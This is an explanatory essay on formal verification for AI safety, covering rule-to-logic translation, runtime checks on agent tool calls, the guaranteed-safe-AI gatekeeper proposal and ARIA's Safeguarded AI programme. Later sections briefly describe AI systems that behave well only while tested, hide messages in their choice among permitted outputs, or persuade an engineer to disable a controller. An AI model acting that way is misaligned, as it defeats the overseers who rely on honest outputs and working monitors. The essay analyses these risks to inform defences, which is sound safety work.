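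Schön and colleagues train a small classifier to answer fixed questions about an instruction, and a program assembles the formula from the answers, so no text is generated. For an instruction to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2, four questions are enough: whether there is a place to visit, which one, whether there is a place to avoid, and which one. On a set of instructions for a mine rover, the method made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate language model the researchers fine-tuned for the task. Its formulas are always well formed, but it can produce only those that its questions cover. A second version handles nested rules by building the formula from the top down, filling in all the symbols on each level at once, so an early mistake carries over to the levels below.

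### A success rate chosen in advance

A user who needs more than a good average can ask for a statistical guarantee. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, let the user choose a success rate, such as 95%. They use *conformal prediction*, a technique that looks at how a model did on solved examples to determine how many of its answers to keep on a new one:

1. The program builds the formula one symbol at a time. At each step it asks a language model ten times for the next symbol and records how often each answer comes up.
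2. Beforehand, the researchers run the same procedure on 200 tasks whose correct formulas they know. For each task, they note the lowest share of answers that the correct symbol received at any step, from either of two language models.
3. They rank the 200 tasks by this number, from highest to lowest. For a 95% target, the number for the 191st task becomes the threshold.
4. On a new task, the program keeps every symbol whose share reaches the threshold. If one symbol is left, it goes into the formula. If several are left, the second language model narrows them down, and if that is not enough, the user chooses.

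The guarantee follows from an argument about rank. If the new task comes from the same source as the 200 others, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 201. The chance that its correct symbols all reach the threshold is therefore at least 191/201, or just over 95%. When they do, the program always keeps the right symbol among its options, and a user who picks it whenever asked ends up with the right formula.

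The researchers tested this on robot delivery tasks of the same kind as the 200, and then on different kinds of task, such as relaying messages, answering people's questions and exploring a building:

| Target | Success on the same kind of task | Success on different kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 79.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 80.5% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 84.5% |

On familiar tasks, the method came very close to its targets, while the model's most frequent answer was right only 87.4% of the time. At the 99% target, users had to help with 4% of the formulas, compared with 36.5% without the second language model.

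The right-hand column shows how much depends on the source of the tasks. The guarantee is an average over tasks from one distribution, so it doesn't apply to any particular sentence. A method could reach 99% while always failing on one rare kind of rule. Calibration on robot deliveries gives no guarantee for a rule about customer data. For that, the company would need a couple of hundred comparable rules with correct formulas, which few companies have.

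The guarantee also assumes that users always recognise the right symbol. That is a lot to ask, given how often even trained people misunderstand "until". The errors can be subtle, too. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the language model wrote

F(monument ∧ photo) ∧ G(monument)

when it should have written

F(monument ∧ photo ∧ G(monument))

The model's version requires the robot to be at the monument from the very beginning.

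The method also cannot resolve real ambiguity. One task told a robot to avoid a region until it reached a certain street "while" making a delivery. This could mean that the delivery could happen at any time, or only after the robot had reached the street. Sundarsingh and colleagues treated the first reading as correct and the second as an error. They acknowledge that the success rate may drop if users read such sentences differently from the people who prepared the calibration tasks.

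### Learning a rule from examples

Sometimes people can't state a rule but can recognise when somebody breaks it. *Specification mining* takes recorded behaviours that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable and searches for a formula satisfied by every acceptable behaviour and no unacceptable one. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys the methods for LTL.

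Some formula always fits if no behaviour is labelled both acceptable and unacceptable, because a program can write down where each acceptable record differs from each unacceptable one. But that formula just encodes the records and is useless for new ones, so most methods look for the smallest formula that fits.

The smallest one can still be wrong. Imagine that the company has three records:

| Message | Recipient | Format | Label |
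|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's address | A colleague | Plain text | Acceptable |
| A price list | A supplier | Plain text | Acceptable |
| A list of customers | A supplier | Spreadsheet | Unacceptable |

The intended rule fits all three records, but so does G¬(spreadsheet), which is shorter. A program that prefers short formulas would choose the shorter one, which bans spreadsheets but lets the agent send customers' addresses to suppliers in plain text. A record of an acceptable spreadsheet would rule this formula out, but somebody has to think of including it.

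Examples of unacceptable behaviour are often scarce, because collecting them can mean letting the harm happen. If a program gets only acceptable examples, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which permits everything. As a remedy, Neider and Roy describe looking for the strictest formula below a given size. This formula may forbid harmless behaviour that the examples happened not to include.

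Wrong labels are another problem. Some methods tolerate them by minimising the share of records that the formula misclassifies. If one record in 1,000 is a genuine leak, the formula "true", which accepts every record, misclassifies only 0.1% of them, so these methods could easily treat the leak as a wrong label.

### Checking an agent's tool calls

Once a rule is written as a formula, a program can check whether the agent's actions satisfy it. *Soteria* (2026) defines an agent's *trace* as the list of its tool calls, each with its arguments and result, and a specification as a logical formula about traces. As with a robot's safety filter, the check doesn't require understanding how the model works internally.

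*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes two earlier systems, AgentSpec and VeriGuard. AgentSpec enforces rules written in a small purpose-built language. When a language model wrote such rules for robots, the rules were right about 96% of the time when they flagged something (precision) and caught 71% of what they should have flagged (recall). In VeriGuard, a language model writes the policy as program code, and a verifier checks the code against a formal contract before anyone uses it. If the proof fails, the system revises the code and tries again.

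Several systems from 2026 use richer rules, and some rely on an *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together:

| System | How it states rules | When it checks them |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Purpose-built rule language | Before each action |
| VeriGuard | Program code with a formal contract | Proof before use, then checks at run time |
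| NOMOS | Conditions that forbid a tool call or must hold before it | Before each tool call |
| *MENTOR* | LTL for the order of tool calls, SMT conditions for their arguments | Before each tool call, or while the model is writing it |
| *VIGIL* | Temporal rules about finite traces | At run time, with one SMT query per decision |

The system in *MENTOR* (2026) also advises the agent which call would bring it closer to finishing its task, which should make it less likely to get stuck. *VIGIL* (2026) covers packaged "skills" that come with written instructions. One of its example rules requires an agent to sample a video at six frames per second.

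Yu and colleagues at the company Corners give the most detailed measurements. Their compiler uses a language model to match each sentence of a written policy to conditions from a list that people prepared. A deterministic program then checks the resulting rules for structural defects that would stop them from working. It found such defects in 29 of the 79 candidate rules for an airline's policy. After the program had repaired or rejected these and merged duplicates, ten rules remained.

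Some translations failed even though their wording looked right. A shop's policy required agents to authenticate the customer first. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get started. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. The structural checks didn't catch this error. The researchers found it by replaying the rule on recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

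Whether a rule forbids or requires something also matters when information is missing. In NOMOS, a prohibition has no effect if the program lacks the fact it depends on, while a precondition blocks the call until that fact is available. Rules that look equivalent can therefore behave differently. If the classifier that detects customer data crashes, "block the message if it contains customer data" lets the message go, while "send the message only once a check has found no customer data" holds it back.

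Yu and colleagues tested the rules on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent was a fairly small open model, with 26 billion parameters, and its instructions always included the full policy. To avoid grading the rules by their own standard, the researchers counted violations with separate rules that they had written by hand:

| | Airline, no check | Airline, with check | Shop, no check | Shop, with check |
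|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to records that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |
| Changes per conversation | 1.41 | 0.46 | 1.34 | 1.28 |

The differences in the share of tasks completed were not statistically significant, but the airline agent became clearly more reliable. It succeeded in all three attempts on 37% of tasks, up from 23%. The check can help because a forbidden change to a booking often ruins the task, and blocking it gives the agent another chance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Yu et al., 2026) makes the same argument and reports that its four hand-written checks raised another model's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

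Some of the airline result also comes from the agent making fewer changes. In a repeat with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations with the check in place, yet it completed 117 tasks. It therefore completed at least 89 tasks without changing any record. The benchmark evidently contains many requests that the agent should refuse, so blocking changes improves results more there than it would in a business where most requests are legitimate.

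Translation failures caused nearly all the remaining violations. Of the 40 in the shop, 21 broke two rules that the compiler had not encoded, and all but one of the others also came from gaps in the compiled rules. The violation rate also depends on how one reads the policy, which required the customer's confirmation before a change. The researchers took this to mean a separate confirmation for each change. If a single "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the airline agent's violation rate without the check falls from 66.3% to 36.8%, and the shop's gain in tasks completed without a violation almost disappears.

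Other work points to limits of such checks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, classifies the guarantees of AgentSpec and similar monitors as covering one step or a short horizon, and warns that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure the agent completes its task safely. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) therefore counts safe and unsafe successes separately, as the third row of the table does. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the content of the trace matters as much as the rule language. If the company's log records that the agent attached a file but not where the file came from, no formula can enforce a rule about files from the customer database.

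### When the formula is right but a predicate is wrong

Suppose the company has done all of this well. The formula G¬(send ∧ customer ∧ external) expresses what managers want, and a program checks it before every tool call without a single error. The classifier behind "customer" misses 2% of the messages that contain customer data. If the agent tries to send n such messages outside the company and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

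1 − 0.98ⁿ

| Messages with customer data | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

The program's own records would show perfect compliance, because whenever the classifier misses customer data in a message, the program treats "customer" as false and allows the message to leave. To keep the chance of a leak below 1% over 50 messages, the classifier could miss no more than about one in 5,000.

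The chance of a leak depends on whether the classifier's errors are independent. A classifier might instead fail on a whole category, such as records in one foreign language. In the extreme case, it has a 2% chance of missing all 50 messages and a 98% chance of catching them all. A leak is then less likely than with independent errors, but it would expose all 50 messages. The expected number of leaked messages is one in either case.

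These errors are harder to deal with than a mistake in the formula, which stays the same until reviewers find it and correct it for good, because a classifier can make a new mistake on every message. The nearest parallel in robotics is the filter that learned from images what counts as spilling, where the proof could be only as reliable as the network's classification of failures.

The problem remains even when other parts of the system use formal methods. *MENTOR* checks its LTL formulas deterministically, but a language model labels the text the formulas refer to. VeriGuard proves its policy code correct before use, but according to Yu and colleagues, a language model fills in the code's inputs during each check.

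NOMOS avoids this by using only facts that a program can look up in tool results or the user's own messages, not the agent's claims. The company could do something similar by marking every file from the customer database and blocking any outgoing message that the agent wrote after opening one. That is much easier to check than the meaning of a text, but it is a different rule. It would block a harmless thank-you note and miss customer details that somebody typed into a chat.

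Such a substitute can greatly reduce an agent's usefulness. In one of Yu's tests, on a workplace chat system, a rule about unknown recipients had no effect because it checked an argument called "recipient", which the chat tools don't have. The compiler replaced it with a broader rule that allowed messages only to targets the user had named. This stopped all 15 harmful actions that had previously got through, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

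### Guidelines that a model learns in training

AI companies also write rules in ordinary language and train their models to follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public examples. Such documents can cover things that nobody has defined as a logical predicate, such as tact or good judgement, and anyone can read them without learning logic. The rules don't have to be translated into formulas, so no meaning is lost in that step.

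But developers can only estimate from tests how much training changes the model's behaviour, and they get no proof that the model complies. If a model handles 300 independent test cases without a breach, its developers can be about 95% confident that it breaks the rule in fewer than 1% of similar cases. Even at a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one breach in 50 cases is 39%, and real cases may differ from the tests.

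The τ²-bench results give some idea of how often an agent can break written rules it has been given. The airline agent had the whole policy in its instructions, but between a third and two-thirds of the changes it made violated that policy, depending on how one counts confirmations. The agent was a small model given the policy as text, so the figures don't show how well a larger model would follow guidelines it had learned in training.

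The customer who wants a copy of her invoice would probably do better with the trained model, which may well send it because the company would obviously want it to. The formal check blocks the invoice unless someone has written an exception for customers who ask for their own data. However, the company can predict the check's decision from its rules and predicates, while it has to run the trained model on her request to find out what the model will do.

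## The argument for guaranteed safe AI, premise by premise

Test results may be enough for a model that handles customer service, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that they are not enough for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, least of all for systems more intelligent than people. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

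### A gatekeeper for powerful AI

The proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, extends the safety filter from cars and drones to any powerful system. The system may carry out whatever computations it needs, but its output goes first to a *gatekeeper*. The output could be a plan, a program or a control policy, and the gatekeeper lets it through only if three components together justify it:

- The *world model* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next.
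- The *safety specification* takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a blackout.
- The *verifier* calculates a range for that number.

Suppose society accepts a blackout risk of one in 10,000 per day. If the verifier can show that a policy's risk is at most one in 50,000, the policy may run. If it can show only that the risk is at most one in 100, the gatekeeper blocks the policy, even though the true risk may be tiny.

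Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: logic that relies on neural networks for some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
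| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |

The rule about customer data, with its trained classifier, is a level 4 specification. A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high level in one component can't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator applies only to the simulator.

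The world model also has to represent both *Bayesian* uncertainty, where the modeller can assign probabilities (such as a 30% chance of cloud tomorrow), and *Knightian* uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, where the modeller can't. For example, a modeller who has no idea how likely a person is to ignore an alarm can include both the case where the person ignores it and the case where they respond, and require the proof to hold for each. The world model therefore returns a set of probability distributions instead of just one.

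A footnote in the paper shows how model errors add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably obeys the rule in the model for n steps will obey it in the world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 1,000, that probability is 97% after 30 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. They also want a monitor and a backup controller. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is, so it makes sense to plan for failures even though some critics find this odd for a guaranteed system.

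### The five premises

This design prevents a catastrophe only if five things are true:

1. Somebody can build an adequate world model.
2. Somebody can specify harm.
3. People or machines can find and check proofs at the scale required.
4. The system is still useful once it has to pass the gatekeeper.
5. People deploy only what passes.

The last premise is political, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that technical solutions are not enough unless the whole world adopts them. Whether the other four hold depends heavily on the task. Balancing a power grid and advising a person are good test cases because instruments can measure a grid's state and limits but not a person's.

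### Modelling the world without simulating all of it

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers verified the Perseverance lander's onboard software before it reached Mars, but nobody proved that the lander would land. By one estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

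He expects the worst AI threats to be much harder to model, because they involve human bodies and minds. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, which was close to the limit of what science could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulator would also need data about the body's starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

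Defenders reply that a proof needs true bounds, not exact predictions. For example, a model that puts tomorrow's temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature.

This reply works well for a power grid. European grids run at a frequency f of 50 cycles per second (50 Hz), in step with heavy spinning turbines. When a power station fails, the missing power P comes out of the energy E stored in the turbines' rotation. That energy is proportional to the square of the frequency, so the frequency falls at a rate of

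P·f / (2E)

Suppose the frequency must stay above 49.5 Hz, the largest power station supplies 1.2 gigawatts, and engineers know only that E lies between 120 and 200 gigajoules. If that station fails, the frequency falls by at most 0.25 Hz per second. If batteries can replace the whole 1.2 gigawatts within a second, the frequency stays above 49.7 Hz for every value of E in the range. The calculation doesn't require predicting individual consumers' behaviour, because a sudden rise in demand just adds to P. A gatekeeper could use the same calculation to reject a schedule that relies on a single 3-gigawatt cable, because losing that cable could lower the frequency by about 0.6 Hz in the second before the batteries took over.

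This model could also be wrong. Two power stations might fail together, or solar panels, which have no spinning mass, might replace so many turbines that E falls below 120. But engineers can state each of these assumptions in a sentence and check it against measurements.

Suppose an AI system advises a woman who is thinking of leaving a steady job to open a bakery. To be safe, a modeller could include every way she might respond to a message. That model would be sound but useless, because almost any message could be followed by some disastrous response, and the gatekeeper would have to block almost all of them. To let any through, the modeller has to rule out some responses, which requires a defensible claim about her psychology.

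Sceptics have challenged defenders of the approach to sketch a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or to write a specification that forbids an AI system to exploit it. The challenge is fair, because some defenders say the approach is meant for systems capable of that kind of manipulation. The same defenders concede that ordinary language is too open a domain for safe chatbots, and they recommend the approach for grids, supply chains and similar systems.

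Dalrymple and colleagues reply more ambitiously that an AI system is most dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could do only if accurate models of the world were possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI system needs to find only one way to manipulate somebody, while a gatekeeper has to know about all of them. The system's knowledge may also be in a network that nobody can interpret. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, adds that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe to rely on. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more hopeful and points to learned models whose error researchers can measure. But an error measured on past data may not hold in the unusual states that a powerful system could bring about.

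They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, answers in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. The explicit model is worth having for the grid, because engineers can test each part, but for the bakery it would mostly be a list of things that nobody knows.

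The dispute over DNA synthesis machines shows that the model needed for a proof depends on the property being proved. Dickson argues that a proof of harmlessness would require simulating whole human bodies for years, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks it would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on Dickson's essay calls this a straw man, because the proposal was to stop the machines from making certain known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both a restriction of this kind and a broader safety check. The restriction would allow a machine to make only sequences on an approved list, which requires no model of the body but would also block useful new sequences. The broader check, an AI system that verifies that the risk from any given sequence is below some bound, is open to the critics' objection.

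### Writing down harm

Most of the specification for the grid is a set of limits on measurable quantities, such as frequency and the current in each line. People still have to make some value judgments, such as which districts lose power first in a shortage, but they can list their decisions.

Advice requires a general definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer one in an appendix. It gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and it includes a *default utility*, which represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if two conditions hold:

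- The outcome has a lower utility than the default.
- A different event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose the AI system tells the woman to open the bakery, and she ends up with a utility of 0.45. If it had advised against it, she would have stayed in her job, with a utility of 0.6, so the second condition holds. The advice harmed her if the default is what she had before, 0.6, but not if it is what new bakers typically achieve, say 0.4. The definition is precise, but whether the advice counts as harm depends on a default that somebody has to choose and on what she would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. The paper presents the definition as a starting point and says that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge.

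The guarantee could instead be that the system never gives advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable proxy, such as whether users say they are satisfied, is easier to check but is subject to *Goodhart's law*: a measure that tracks something well tends to stop doing so once a system optimises for it. A gatekeeper that screens advice using a proxy for harm could approve advice that is harmful in ways the proxy misses.

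A narrower rule might cover what the adviser does but not what it recommends. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a verified boundary through which all of an agent's actions must pass. Such a boundary could stop the adviser from moving the woman's money or writing to her employer. But by design it does not check what the agent's text means, so the paper places truthfulness, deception and manipulation, the main risks of advice, outside its scope.

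Dalrymple and colleagues argue that most other approaches to AI safety also require developers to formalise what they want. This is only partly true, because developers who train a model on written guidelines don't have to define harm in a formula, although they give up the proof of safety.

### Finding proofs and checking them

AI progress since 2024 has made the third premise more plausible. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, and a checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for the proof, as long as the checker is sound.

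Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far too many for today's verification tools. The gatekeeper avoids this problem when it verifies the model's output instead of the model. For example, a day's schedule for a grid is short enough to check against equations. But if the output is itself a large neural network that will control the grid, the problem returns, and engineers need a certificate function that they can verify separately. So far they have managed this only for fairly small networks.

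*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no finite formal verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case that complies with a policy if the cases can be arbitrarily complex. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for the gatekeepers of AI agents. These limits weaken the proposal less than the papers' titles suggest. A gatekeeper that rejects everything without a valid proof will turn away some safe plans, but this does not make it accept unsafe ones. The AI system can look for a different plan that it can prove safe. Rejecting safe plans does make the system less useful, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

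A clever AI system could also misuse the freedom that a specification leaves. If 1,000 schedules are all acceptable, its choice among them can carry a hidden message of about ten bits, perhaps to another AI system. Defenders propose also requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that fits the specification. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which carries at most one bit. Grid engineers could arrange this by asking for the cheapest safe schedule and fixing a rule for ties. The question about the bakery has no single correct answer, so the remedy doesn't work there.

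### How much useful work gets through

A verified grid controller could be very valuable, and it could hand over to the existing controller whenever it found no proof. Other tasks are less suited to this approach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, compares an AI system that writes verified code with a human physicist. The physicist can typically write a program that steers a rocket, but not one that recognises her mother the way she does. Restricting a system to what it can write as verified code therefore removes some of its abilities.

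Panigrahy and Sharan prove a related result in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. Under their strict definitions, a system that is both accurate and trusted must sometimes do worse than a person. This is a minor loss for a grid with a backup controller, but few people would use an adviser that declined every question about jobs, money or marriage.

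Competition makes this worse. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is best. He also thinks it would be too easy to turn a harmless tool into an agent, because somebody would only have to ask the tool for the best next action, carry it out, and repeat.

Critics have also accused advocates of changing the subject, because they discuss closed, well-understood systems when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general-purpose AI when arguing that guarantees matter. Defenders answer that many narrow applications can add up to wide coverage, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do. That is a good reason to build such systems, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the original one. For example, a proof about a grid controller does not prevent a chatbot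 from persuading an engineer to switch the controller off.

### Whether people would deploy only what passes

Governments already require strong evidence of safety for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to meet the same requirement. They expect verifying a new system to take little work once good specifications and tools exist, which would give developers less reason to cut corners. They also expect that rival companies or countries could check each other's proofs without trusting each other, much as inspections made some nuclear treaties possible.

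Dickson questions the second of these. Even if a proof is valid, a buyer has to know that it describes the machine she is using and not a slightly different one. If she is using a chatbot on a distant server, she can't check this directly. Defenders suggest cryptographic signatures and tamper-proof hardware, which could tie a proof to a particular machine. Dickson expects this would still require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

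Commercial pressure may be a bigger obstacle. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, first author on the 2024 paper, told *The Guardian* that the world "may not have time" to prepare for the risks of advanced AI (Milmo, *Humanity 'may not have time' to prepare for risks posed by AI*, 2026). He also warned that economic incentives could lead companies to deploy powerful AI before safety science catches up (DigiconAsia, *UK AI expert warns of accelerating safety risks*, 2026).

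### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple was then running Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It was the largest test of these ideas described in this literature. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The political aim was for that success to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

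The technical plan changed first. In June 2025, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), invited organisations to apply for the programme's main machine-learning grant, which offered £18 million to develop AI systems that could work with the programme's modelling and proof tools. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published in late November, Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the grant was meant to produce would soon arrive anyway, and that the programme probably would not have chosen a winner.

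The programme's political aim changed after Nora Ammann took over in the spring of 2026. She published a new thesis in May. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and the £18 million has gone into its modelling and proof tools.

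The first change supports the third premise, because ARIA expects general-purpose AI to become good at finding proofs without special funding. The second counts against the fifth premise, and the people who made it wanted the gatekeeper to succeed. ARIA still pursues guarantees but no longer counts on everyone adopting them. For example, a water company can install a verified firewall whether or not AI developers agree to anything.

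Cybersecurity is also a sensible place to start because the world model can be fairly small. An earlier American programme, HACMS, produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. The work was slow and expensive, and ARIA wants to find out whether AI can make it faster and cheaper. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for three to six teams that will build verified components. According to ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, the teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will try to break each system. Critics have complained that the field has little to show beyond plans, and this work should provide much better evidence than more position papers would. Even if the teams succeed completely, they will have shown that proofs can protect software, but not that proofs can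 make advice safe.

### What people still have to check when proofs are cheap

If AI systems do most of the proving, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". In the grid example, a program can check a million-line proof overnight, but it can't determine whether 49.5 Hz is the right limit, whether the turbines will always store at least 120 gigajoules, or whether two power stations could fail in the same second.

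The need to review specifications and assumptions limits how much time automated proofs can save. Suppose a verified component takes ten days of expert work, nine for the proof and one for the review. If AI does the whole proof, the expert work falls to one day, and further progress in proving can't reduce it. If AI agents then produce 50 components a week, the organisation needs ten full-time reviewers. If it has only two, most components will either be used without a proper review or not be used at all.

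In experiments, people did only slightly better than chance at reviewing specifications. Ammann's programme is therefore funding tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions and show them to a person. The goal is to let a small team audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. Early tests of similar tools were encouraging, but those tests involved short formulas rather than models of a national grid.

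Auditors also have to watch for rules that are true only because they apply to nothing. For example, "every payment above £10,000 needs approval" is trivially true in a model that contains no payments. *Containment Verification* describes a failure in which the verifier accepts the specification and three further automatic checks pass, yet nothing monitors safety while the system runs. The checks don't establish whether each part of the safety rule applies to anything. Auditors can ask for a case in which the rule blocks something. If nobody can produce one, the proof may be worthless.

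Another danger is that reviewers will rely on AI systems to explain what a specification means. Unlike a proof, an AI system's plain-English summary of a rule can't be checked by a small program. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit of using AI in this work depends on how reliable and well aligned the systems are. Counterexamples are safer than summaries. If an AI system finds a schedule that the specification permits but that would black out a city, an engineer can confirm this with a calculation, without trusting the system. But if the system reports that it found nothing, she has to trust its account of how thoroughly it searched.

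Some of the remaining questions are not technical. Engineers can calculate the cost of cutting the risk of a blackout from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, but they have no special authority to decide whether that is worth the money. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally set such limits, and Ammann's programme also funds research on how to combine the preferences of different groups. A grid's customers could debate an acceptable blackout rate and later compare it with the actual rate, but people setting limits for the adviser would first have to agree on what counts as a normal life for someone who might open a bakery.
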